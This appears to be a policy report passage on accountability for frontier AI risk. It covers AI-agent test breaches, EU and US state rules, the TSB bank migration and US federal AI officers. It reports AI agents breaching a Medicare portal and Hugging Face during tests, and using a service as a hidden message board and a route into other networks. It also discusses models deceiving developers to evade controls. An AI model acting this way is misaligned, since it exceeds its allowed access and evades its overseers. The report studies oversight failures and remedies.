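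OpenAI then waited at least another 29 days. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating and give agencies a detailed account, though the email it eventually sent was only five paragraphs long. Its aim is understandable, since an early warning can be wrong. But OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later, and it now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

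It sent the email to an address where members of the public report security problems, which the agency checked once a day. Staff therefore took almost 36 hours to see it, and a weekend passed before they began confirming the problem. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister, met Altman earlier in September and said Altman had not mentioned the breach.

OpenAI has not said who decided to wait or who chose that address. According to another Fortune article (2026), no US law required the company to disclose such incidents, while the EU requires developers to report serious ones within 15 days. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, says the company refused to answer.

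OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but Hugging Face was already investigating and had some of the same evidence. Services Australia knew nothing about the Medicare breach, so it depended much more on OpenAI to disclose it.

Australia at least had a parliamentary committee that could demand an explanation. OpenAI apologised and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to the committee (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026). There the company admitted that its initial responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

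### Who took on which duties afterwards

OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must pass on a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a test or approve its restart, and who coordinates notices to outsiders. These responsibilities were unclear in July. OpenAI moved some staff to security, safety and alignment, but it did not say how many or name the people who would make these decisions.

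The most useful change may be a rule for the most severe alerts from the new reasoning monitors. Responders should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, the test continued because staff didn't think they had enough reason to stop it. The new rule makes stopping the default, so responders don't have to argue for it first. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

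Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It promised to monitor test records continuously, secure its connections to outside partners and examine its contractors more rigorously. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also lists organisational changes and a temporary halt in training. In its July account, Anthropic did not give the name or job title of the person who must now confirm that a contractor's environment is sealed.

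Irregular is setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about security and containment. It also plans to agree on each test's setup with its clients and document it. Before every run, it plans to recheck invented company names, because someone may have registered a matching domain since the last check.

The Australian government set up a taskforce to review how it handles cyber incidents involving AI. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the minister responsible for Services Australia asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected government platform.

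### Would an owner on each side have closed the gap?

Suppose that, for the tests that went wrong, Anthropic had named an owner for the instructions to Claude and Irregular had named one for the machines. The owner at Anthropic believes the test has no internet access and writes the instructions accordingly. The owner at Irregular sets up the machines the way they think the client wants. Both could do their jobs conscientiously and still leave the machines connected to the internet, because neither has to check that the instructions match the machines.

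Naming an owner on each side would therefore probably not have closed the gap between the two companies. One person needs to be accountable for making sure the two sides' work matches, and that person should probably work for the developer, which knows most about what the model can do, decides which safeguards to remove and can refuse to start the test. Irregular's owner would still isolate the environment and confirm the settings in writing. Because a written confirmation could repeat the same misunderstanding, somebody else would then check the connection from inside the environment before each batch of runs.

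This check would take time, which is scarce when clients want results in two or three days, and contractors may not want clients inspecting their systems. But the check is little work compared with reviewing 141,006 runs afterwards, and a developer could make it a condition of the contract.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to attribute to a missing owner, because no contractor was running the environment. But information was still lost between teams within OpenAI. A single owner entitled to hear about every alert would have had a better chance of connecting the May observations with what responders found on July 5, and might then have kept the tests closed on July 7.

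They might also have restarted them. The responders on June 27 knew that agents were using the service as a message board and a route into other parts of the network, and they still saw no need to stop. An owner who wanted the test results could easily have made the same judgement. For this kind of decision, a rule that makes stopping the default and requires a second person to approve any restart might help more than naming an owner.

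Making one person responsible at OpenAI and another at the agency would probably have helped most with the Medicare notification, because the task was simple once OpenAI knew about the breach. OpenAI needed someone who had to warn the agency by a fixed deadline, even if the investigation was unfinished, and the agency needed someone an outside company could reach at any hour. The two would also have needed each other's contact details, or the warning could still have ended up in an inbox that staff checked once a day.

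## Laws and codes that make developers assign responsibility

After the test breaches, OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves which duties to reassign and how much to disclose about them. The EU and three US states have begun to limit that choice. They want developers of the most capable models to decide and document who manages catastrophic risks. From 2028, Illinois will also require the largest developers to let an outsider check this.

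### Four responsibilities in the EU code

The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. A code of practice describes one way to comply, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may choose another. Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines four kinds of responsibility for "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm from the most capable models.

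| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent council or board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who also run research or products, with parts delegated to the managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and watching the owners, including by assessing risks | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
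| Assurance | Telling the board whether all of this is adequate | For example a head of internal audit, backed by an audit team and outside reviewers where appropriate |

The code presumes that a company arranged as the last column describes has defined its responsibilities clearly, but other arrangements can also qualify. Small companies get simpler versions.

This is close to the three lines of defence, with a board committee above them. Under the code, the people who run research or products own the risk, presumably because they create it and can do the most about it, and a different executive monitors them. Jared Kaplan, as Anthropic's chief science officer, could therefore own the risk from its models, but he would be a poor fit for the monitoring role. Anthropic would need to give that role to another executive or argue that its own system works equally well.

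*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses how an internal audit team could provide the assurance needed under Commitment 8, and notes that companies can outsource some or all of the work.

The code requires signatories to assign responsibility to roles and bodies, but they don't have to name a person. OpenAI's published framework, for example, names two companies and a board. Signatories must describe in their safety framework how they assign responsibility, and give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. They need to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks, so officials may know who is responsible for something when the public doesn't.

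Commitment 8 also assigns responsibility by company level, not by task. An executive responsible for cyber risk could delegate it to the managers of several research areas without making clear which of them must check that a test environment is sealed. The commitment does not cover work shared with a testing contractor either, which is where Anthropic and Irregular went wrong.

### Resources and risk culture

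Boards must check whether the people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power. At OpenAI, information was missing during the July 5 incident, and the Superalignment team reportedly lacked computing power.

The list leaves out authority, so an owner could have all four resources and still be unable to delay a release. Elsewhere the code says developers should go ahead only if the risk is acceptable, but Commitment 8 doesn't say who may stop them when it isn't.

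Signatories also promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". Several of the code's suggested indicators of this are easy to check, such as whether anonymous surveys show that staff understand the safety framework and feel able to raise concerns, whether people use the internal reporting channels, and whether anyone acts on the reports. These indicators are only examples, so a company can pick the ones it does well on.

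### Who signed, and what the Commission can do

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to obey the AI Act.

The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models during their first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The AI Act lets the Commission fine developers that break it, intentionally or through negligence, up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that ignores Commitment 8 loses its simplest way of showing that it complied with the Act, but the Commission would still have to identify a breach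 of the Act itself to fine it.

Whether the Commission can use these powers well depends on its staff. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter published a statement with it in 2025, supporting the expansion of the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They had also noticed that employees of the office, which would check how companies assign foreseen work, were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier of AI.

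### California, New York and Illinois

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest models, and then convened a working group to devise a policy framework (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). SB 53 followed in September 2025 and mostly requires developers to publish plans and stick to them. New York and Illinois copied much of it. The Illinois bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

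The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning those that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Internal governance | Developer describes its practices in a published framework | The same, "in detail" | Published framework covers it, and an auditor assesses the senior staff in charge |
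| Named contacts for the state | None | Three | Yes |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who pays | The company | The company | The company |

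Lawyers disagree about when the duty to have a framework starts in Illinois. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says it starts in 2028, as the audits do, while DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives 2028 only for the audits. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantial rewrite in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so older summaries of that law can be misleading.

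On assigning responsibility, *California SB 53* (2025) requires a developer only to describe how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". A developer could satisfy this by giving responsibility to either a committee or one officer. Neither California nor New York requires a senior executive to sign the framework or approve a release.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to give the state the names of their main, second and third contacts, and to update them when they change. A developer that fails to file this information faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The contacts answer officials' questions and need not have any authority over safety work. Still, having such contacts would have helped in the Medicare case, where part of the problem was that neither side knew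 whom to call.

Illinois comes closest to requiring developers to put a senior person with real authority in charge of safety work. From 2028 the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out the framework. The auditor could therefore examine whether the person in charge has the power to delay a release. But DLA Piper points out that the Act doesn't define "internal controls". It is also unclear whether a company with nobody suitable would break the law or only get a bad report.

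California and New York also require the framework to cover decisions to use a model extensively inside the company. A large developer must send the state a summary of the risks from this use, by default every three months. In California the developer can set another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state has to agree to it. Anthropic lets staff use models before the alignment audit is finished. This appears to be legal under both laws, but the company has to explain how it manages the risk.

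### Which incidents count

The California and New York laws would probably not have made OpenAI report most of what happened in 2026, because they define a critical safety incident narrowly. An incident qualifies if someone died or was injured, or if a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage) caused harm. It also qualifies if a model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. A prosecutor could argue that the Hugging Face attack was this third kind of incident, but OpenAI would have a decent defence. This may be one reason California sued under older laws.

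The EU code covers such cases more clearly. The often-quoted 15-day reporting limit applies to serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning of their model's involvement, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by August 12 and emailed the agency on September 10. A five-day limit would have expired on August 17 at the latest.

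All these reports go to regulators or other authorities, so a developer could meet every deadline without contacting the organisation its model had attacked. The authority might pass on the warning, but the victim would then depend on officials reading the report and acting on it.

Employees can also alert the state to safety problems. California's SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the same features in Illinois as an advance on California, although SB 53 already contains them. The new protection in SB 53 covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an infrastructure engineer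 who reports an open network connection might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Seoul and the White House

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry them out. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in February 2025, when xAI, one of the signatories, had only a draft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies. The commitments set no standard for how roles should be assigned, so a company could meet that requirement with almost any arrangement.

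The White House accord of September 2026 is more specific and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It may change little for the leading developers, since OpenAI already had a board committee for safety and Anthropic had promised a yearly outside review of whether it follows its own procedures. OpenAI reached agreements with four outside assessors in November, but these are not for audits of its internal controls.

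The Seoul and White House commitments are voluntary, and no regulator can fine a company just for ignoring them. But California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, so a developer that copies its commitments into that framework makes them enforceable. Developers that understand this may prefer to leave them out.

### One skipped test

Suppose the imagined developer plans to release a model on September 1, 2028, when all these rules should be in force. Its framework requires a test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the test falls behind schedule in August. The head of evaluations thinks the safety officer has agreed to wait for it, while the safety officer thinks it is finished. The company releases the model without completing the test, although nobody decided to waive it.

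| Instrument | Who should notice | Who must report it, and where | Who can be fined |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | The monitoring executive, then internal audit | The developer, in its report on the model to the AI Office | The developer |
| California SB 53 | Whoever the developer's framework makes responsible | The developer, in its public report on the model | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | The developer |
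| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, and later the outside auditor | The developer in its public report, then the auditor in the audit report | The developer |
| Seoul commitments | Whoever the company chose | Nobody | Nobody |
| White House accord | The company's internal controls, the outside auditor or the board committee | Nobody has a legal duty | Nobody |

In the EU, the developer must complete a full risk assessment before it puts the model on the market, and the AI Office should receive an unredacted report by then. The developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one and the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith. An official who reads the full report carefully should notice if a result is missing, but that could be three weeks after release.

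Under the state laws, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases the model. If the company skipped a test that its framework requires and the summary says the test was run, the state can seek a penalty for the false statement unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. That exception might well apply if the summary's author repeated a colleague's assurance. But the company has still failed to follow its own framework, and SB 53 has no good-faith exception for that failure. A summary that disclosed the skipped test would avoid the false statement but give the attorney general evidence of the breach.

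The skipped test is not a critical safety incident, so neither the 15-day nor the 72-hour deadline applies. For the omission to be discovered, someone has to spot the gap in a public document or an employee has to speak up. In Illinois, the auditor may also find it, possibly months later. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the audit report.

For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of that revenue, in California. If waiting two weeks for the test would cost $20 million in sales, a $1 million fine would not outweigh the gain from skipping it, even if the company were sure to be fined. Such a company probably worries more about bad publicity and private lawsuits over any harm.

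None of these penalties falls on the head of evaluations or the safety officer. By contrast, British regulators fined a manager at TSB personally. A fine on an AI company affects these employees only if management holds them responsible, for instance through pay or promotion. The law also can't help if the person responsible for the test doesn't know in August that it is late, because the outsiders in the table would hear of the delay only after the model is public.

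### Paperwork, or something to test?

A company can hire lawyers to write a page on internal governance, publish it and change nothing. Its safety checks could become a formality, like the nurses' double-checks, which were routine but rarely independent. SB 53 also gives developers a reason to be vague, because a developer that commits to little in its framework is less likely to violate it. The law firm Akerman noted that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

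An auditor needs a written requirement to test against. A framework that states only that "the company ensures appropriate testing before deployment" gives them very little to check. Suppose instead that the framework requires the head of evaluations to finish the biological tests two weeks before release, and the safety officer to delay the release if the tests are late. The auditor can then pick a release, ask for the date of the test, check whether the safety officer saw the result, and find out what happened the last time a test ran late. They may find that nobody has ever told the safety officer about a late test, which is worth knowing whatever the policy requires.

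Illinois will be the first US state to have an auditor check how AI companies manage risk. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor can see whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The auditor must assess the designation of senior staff even if a company's framework is vague, so a vague framework offers less protection than it does in California.

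The reply seems right to me only where somebody really does the testing.

No US law requires an outside audit before 2028, a date Illinois lawmakers pushed back from 2027. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, although the Illinois Act has rules on independence and conflicts of interest. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, said that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms were capable of the work (Rewind 93.5, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Accountants know how to test whether a control operates, but they may need help to judge whether a test for biological-weapons risk was any good.

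The state has no explicit right to see the unredacted audit report. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details, but it would struggle to justify removing a finding that its safety officer had no power to delay a release. An auditor would need only one interview and the records of a single late test to make that finding.

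## TSB's 2018 computer migration: a named manager held personally liable

The EU and US rules on AI provide for fines on companies, while British banking regulators can also fine the manager responsible. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system that wasn't ready. Up to 1.9 million of them could not bank online, some for several weeks, according to BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. Regulators later fined the bank and Carlos Abarca, its chief information officer, who was legally responsible for much of the preparation.

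### What the regime required of Abarca

The Senior Managers Regime took effect for British banks on March 7, 2016. It designates certain top jobs as "senior management functions", and regulators must approve anyone who takes one. Each of these managers has a statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of who is responsible for what. The managers must take reasonable steps to ensure their part of the bank follows the rules. If they don't, regulators can fine them or ban them from such jobs.

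A senior manager is therefore not automatically liable when something goes wrong. In its *Final Notice* (2023) on Abarca, the Prudential Regulation Authority asked whether he had acted within "the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position. This test holds managers accountable for their process rather than for outcomes, which Lerner and Tetlock found more likely to improve people's thinking. However, the regulator investigated here only after a bad outcome.

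Abarca was responsible for designing and managing the migration. He also owned the risk, listed in the bank's register, that the migration would make services unstable. He and another senior manager shared the duty to follow the regulator's outsourcing rules, and his part included the main supplier, SABIS, which was owned by TSB's Spanish parent company, Sabadell. Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB in October 2015, so he must have known the supplier well, but he also had to judge an organisation he had recently led.

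### The date came before the plan

TSB had once been part of Lloyds and still rented its computer systems, with an option to stay on them until 2024. Sabadell wanted TSB to use a British version of Sabadell's platform by the end of 2017. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) on the bank, TSB chose November 5, 2017 for the main move by working backwards from that date. Once the data had moved, TSB would have almost no way to return to the old system.

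In September 2017 the bank was far behind schedule and decided to make a new plan. Nine days later, almost a month before the board approved that plan, the bank announced that it would migrate in the first quarter of 2018. Consultants had estimated that user testing would last until May 2018 at the current pace, or until the end of February if the bank dropped some of the tests. The new plan contained slightly more tests than the consultants' shorter list, yet it scheduled nearly all of them to finish by the end of December 2017.

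The plan also included 15 principles to reduce risk. TSB departed from three of them and lost several other safeguards.

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Finish testing what the system does by January, before most other tests | Testing continued into April, alongside tests that should have followed it |
| Repeat earlier tests at the end, in case new code had broken something | No separate phase for lack of time, though staff did some of this work during other tests |
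| Use a separate copy of the live system for testing | Not available before launch |
| Test performance with both data centres running | Staff tested only one |
| Have the bank's risk team oversee the migration | Executives asked the team to wind down its work on April 8, two weeks before launch |

Because the project was late, the executives stopped the risk team's independent check when the bank most needed it. They did not want the work to distract staff or raise new problems that nobody had time to fix.

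Tech Monitor's *TSB’s Slaughter and May Report* adds that when internet banking missed its original performance target, the bank lowered the target. The article describes an independent review by the law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB commissioned and published in November 2019. City AM's *TSB’s IT boss ‘kept board in dark’ ahead of tech meltdown* reports that Sabadell refused to provide documents for the review, which was an important limitation.

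### Why nobody tested both data centres

The new platform had two data centres that would share the work, so that either could take over if the other failed. At a meeting on February 28, 2018, TSB decided to test them together. The test would have interrupted services already running on the platform, including cash machines. SABIS proposed testing only one centre instead, and TSB agreed.

Suppliers had not set up both centres correctly. This undermined the seemingly sensible argument that if one centre could handle the expected number of customers, two could manage easily. After the launch, the system sometimes sent a customer who had logged in through one centre to the other for the next step. The second centre had no record of the login, so the customer saw a message that the session had expired.

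A test with both centres might have revealed this, but it would have taken the cash machines offline for three or four hours. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that TSB's staff made the decision not to run one informally, did not record it and did not tell the committees that should have considered it. The staff regarded it as a purely technical choice with no risk.

Nobody recognised this as a waiver. The people who granted it saw no reason to report it, so Abarca couldn't weigh it, even though he formally owned the risk of instability. A rule requiring written approval for any departure from a planned test would have worked better here, because it doesn't depend on someone first noticing the danger.

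### A letter of confidence becomes an assurance

SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors and considered four of them critical. On April 4 it asked these four to confirm they were ready. The next day it sent Abarca a letter reporting that three had done so and that some tests were unfinished. SABIS wrote that "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". The fourth confirmation arrived on April 10. All but one of the confirmations listed unfinished work.

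Abarca did not ask SABIS for an updated letter. On April 17 he signed a statement for the board. Its one paragraph about SABIS ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The letter, which warned about unfinished tests, was in an electronic archive of evidence but not in the board's papers.

On April 10, before any executive had finished a statement of readiness, the board agreed to give up its contractual right to a copy of the Lloyds system instead of the new one. On April 18 it considered the launch, with a 972-page memo. Four of the twelve executives' statements were still incomplete, and eight essential functions had not passed their tests or received a workaround. The board authorised a subcommittee to start the migration once staff had dealt with these problems. The subcommittee approved the migration the next day, and the new system went live on April 22.

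The regulator had raised concerns on April 4 and again on April 13, when it asked TSB to explain which risks it was accepting and why. The board discussed these concerns and was satisfied with the executives' answers.

TSB (2019) defended the decision by pointing to nine successful rehearsals and early launches, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and assurances from executives and suppliers. None of this showed whether both data centres could serve all of TSB's customers at once. IBM, which TSB brought in to help after the launch, found no evidence that the bank had applied rigorous criteria for going live, according to Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown*.

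Slaughter and May and the bank also disagreed about how many defects remained open at launch. The law firm counted 4,424. TSB counted 4,396 but argued that only 98 of them concerned the migration. Slaughter and May replied that the bank had wrongly excluded several major categories. A board can learn little from the total number of defects unless someone has agreed beforehand which ones should stop the launch.

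### What Abarca had failed to do

The data moved successfully, but the disruption affected all 550 of TSB's branches and its telephone, internet and mobile banking. Attacks by fraudsters peaked at 70 times the normal level. TSB did not resolve all the problems until December 10. Williams (2019), in *TSB board 'lacked common sense' in lead-up to IT meltdown*, puts the cost to the bank at £370 million and reports that the chief executive, Paul Pester, stepped down.

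In December 2022 TSB agreed to pay £48.65 million in fines. According to the Bank of England, which includes the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), £29.75 million went to the Financial Conduct Authority and £18.9 million to the PRA. Both regulators had reduced their fines by 30% because TSB settled.

The PRA fined Abarca £81,620 in April 2023. It found that he had failed to take three steps:

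- He did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS's abilities after problems with the services that had moved early.
- He did not make sure that he or his team got enough assurance about what SABIS and its critical subcontractors had actually finished, or about how SABIS managed those companies.
- He did not look at the risks of the whole outsourcing arrangement, and relied too heavily on SABIS's letter without investigating or challenging it.

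The regulator did not accept that contracts with the subcontractors were enough, even if the contracts followed its rules. It wrote that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities".

The Prudential Regulation Authority based the fine on 15% of Abarca's income for the previous tax year, which was about £777,000. It then deducted 30% because he settled, which left a fine of about a tenth of that income. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, or had deliberately broken the rules.

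The decision to test only one data centre was one of the bank's most serious mistakes. The regulator dealt with it in its case against the bank and did not include it among the failings for which Abarca was personally liable.

### Did it help to name him?

Naming Abarca did some good before the launch. He had enough authority to influence the date, and the regulator calls him "instrumental" in the decision to postpone the migration in 2017. He also had to put his assurance about SABIS in writing. But the threat of a personal fine did not lead him to ask for a new letter in April 2018, which would have taken little time. He may not have taken the threat seriously, since the regime was only two years old.

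The manager's assurance may have made others less careful. The board relied on his word that SABIS was ready. Other executives relied on his department to confirm the performance tests, and it sent them a two-page summary at 5:19 p.m. the day before the board met. The summary did not mention any risk from testing only one data centre. The PRA warned that a bank should not concentrate its expertise in one person, because this can undermine an otherwise careful system of checks.

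Slaughter and May concluded that Abarca knew of shortcomings he should have reported to the chief executive and the directors, and that the directors should have challenged the executives' account of the testing more strongly. The bank's chairman disputed that the board had missed opportunities to spot the problems.

After the launch, the regulator could compare what Abarca did with a written list of his duties, so it didn't have to work out from scratch who was responsible for SABIS. This partly solved Thompson's problem of many hands. But the regulator took almost five years to fine him, too late to help TSB's customers. The case may help the next bank more, because its chief information officer now knows not to rely on a supplier's letter alone.

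TSB could have made Abarca's statement much more useful by requiring him to attach the letter and list each test, the date SABIS finished it and anything still outstanding. The same requirement would help an AI developer that relies on a contractor to isolate a test. A colleague can check "the supplier finished this test on April 3" far more easily than "the supplier is confident".

### Evidence from other banks and from auditors

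One case can't show whether naming managers works in general. When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, most of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved people's behaviour. That is mildly encouraging, but the firms were answering their own regulator, and the survey had no comparison group.

Regulators have rarely fined senior managers. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. So few cases could mean that the regime makes managers careful or that regulators seldom use it.

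Research on auditors provides better comparisons. Britain began requiring the partner in charge of a company's audit to sign the report in their own name, for financial years starting from April 2008. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Audit Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) found signs that audits improved afterwards, such as more qualified opinions (in which the auditor objects to part of the accounts) and what appeared to be less manipulation of profits. Audit fees also rose. But the change came during the financial crisis, which may itself have made auditors more cautious.

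In the United States, audit firms have had to name the partner in a public filing since 2017, but the partner doesn't have to sign the report personally. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared affected audits with control groups and found little evidence that quality improved. The filing may have added little pressure because American partners already faced inspections and lawsuits, and a name in a database may feel less personal than a signature. For an AI developer, these results suggest that publishing an owner's name is no substitute for giving that person enough time, information and authority.

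### Banks that use AI, and the 2025 reforms

The regime also covers a bank's use of AI, through existing senior roles. At larger banks, for example, the head of operations is usually responsible for technology. In 2022 the regulators asked whether banks needed a separate senior manager for AI, and most respondents thought the existing rules were sufficient.

A bank that buys a chatbot is therefore still responsible for how it uses the chatbot, and the relevant manager should ask the developer what it tested and what it left out. If the developer's evaluations team skips a test, the regulator can ask the bank's manager why they relied on the developer. But it can't use these rules to fine the developer's head of evaluations, who was responsible for getting the test done, because the regime doesn't apply to them.

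In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed making the regime less burdensome. Banks would have more time to seek approval for temporary replacements and could send regulators updated statements of responsibilities less often. The Treasury also wanted to take the rules on certifying less senior staff out of legislation, so that the regulators could write simpler ones. The proposals kept the duty to take reasonable steps. During a long technical project, though, less frequent updates could lead the regulator to contact a manager who has already handed the work to someone else.

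## US federal agencies: chief AI officers who approve or waive safety checks

US federal agencies use AI to help doctors examine patients, identify people during law enforcement operations and answer veterans' phone calls. Since 2024 every agency has had to put a senior person in charge, as British banks must. This chief AI officer promotes the use of AI, oversees its risks and can waive a required safety check. These rules cover AI that the government uses, and are separate from its tests of developers' models before release.

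### The rules since April 2025

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, writes the rules. In April 2025 its director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum directed agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks", but also to put seven safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI.

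AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes this for 15 categories of use, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who can keep a government benefit. It excludes national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to adopt the safeguards. Other agencies must:

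- test the system before deployment
- complete an impact assessment before deployment
- monitor the system for harm and poor performance
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer a human review and an appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that their high-impact AI systems had the required safeguards. They had to stop using any system that lacked one, unless the chief AI officer had waived that safeguard.

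Much of this came from the Biden administration. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had already required agencies to have chief AI officers and to apply safeguards to AI that affected rights or safety. The main change was to the definition of which AI needs safeguards. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) explains that the old rules applied when AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. A system that strongly influences a decision, but is only one of several things an official considers, may no longer be covered.

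M-25-21 still applied in August 2026, when the government's personnel office used it to classify hiring tools, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports. In September, President Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official communications but did not require them to reissue older documents, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026).

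### One system from proposal to use

Suppose a benefits agency wants to use AI to decide who no longer qualifies for a disability payment. The table shows who would be involved under M-25-21 and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025).

| Stage | Who does it or decides | Who else must hear of it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide that the use is not high-impact after all | An "appropriate" official | Chief AI officer; OMB on request | A summary with reasons |
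| Run a pilot without the full safeguards | Chief AI officer certifies it | Participants, where possible | An entry in the agency's yearly inventory of AI uses |
| Test the system | The agency, or the supplier using the agency's data | OMB on request | Whether testing took place, once the system is fully deployed |
| Assess its impact | Agency staff, with a reviewer from outside the development team | The official who accepts the risk | Whether an assessment exists, once the system is fully deployed |
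| Accept the risk | An official at the "lowest appropriate level" signs | OMB on request | No name required |
| Waive a safeguard | Chief AI officer only | OMB, within 30 days | A summary with reasons |

The head of the disability programme would probably sign to accept the system's risk, because the memorandum encourages agencies to give this role to the official accountable for the system's results. That official knows the programme well but benefits most if the AI processes cases faster. The chief AI officer sets up the process and mainly decides on exceptions.

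If the supplier won't share its code, the agency can submit sample cases to the system and study the answers, or give the supplier the cases and ask for the results. The second method leaves the agency relying on the supplier's word, much as TSB did. The reviewer of the impact assessment must not have helped develop the system, but may still report to the official who wants to use it.

The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or if it would unacceptably impede critical operations. Running late is not in itself a ground for a waiver, but if the agency already relied on the system, the officer could argue that switching it off would delay payments. The officer must make the decision personally, put the reasons in writing and renew the waiver every year. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can also let use begin before a check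 is complete, but a federal officer has to justify each waiver to OMB. OMB learns of the waiver afterwards, and the memorandum gives it no explicit power to refuse. Agencies can set stricter rules, and the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

A pilot needs less justification. It must be limited in scale and duration, but M-25-21 sets no maximum for either. The agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable and let people opt out where possible. Some people could still lose their payments before the agency finishes testing the system.

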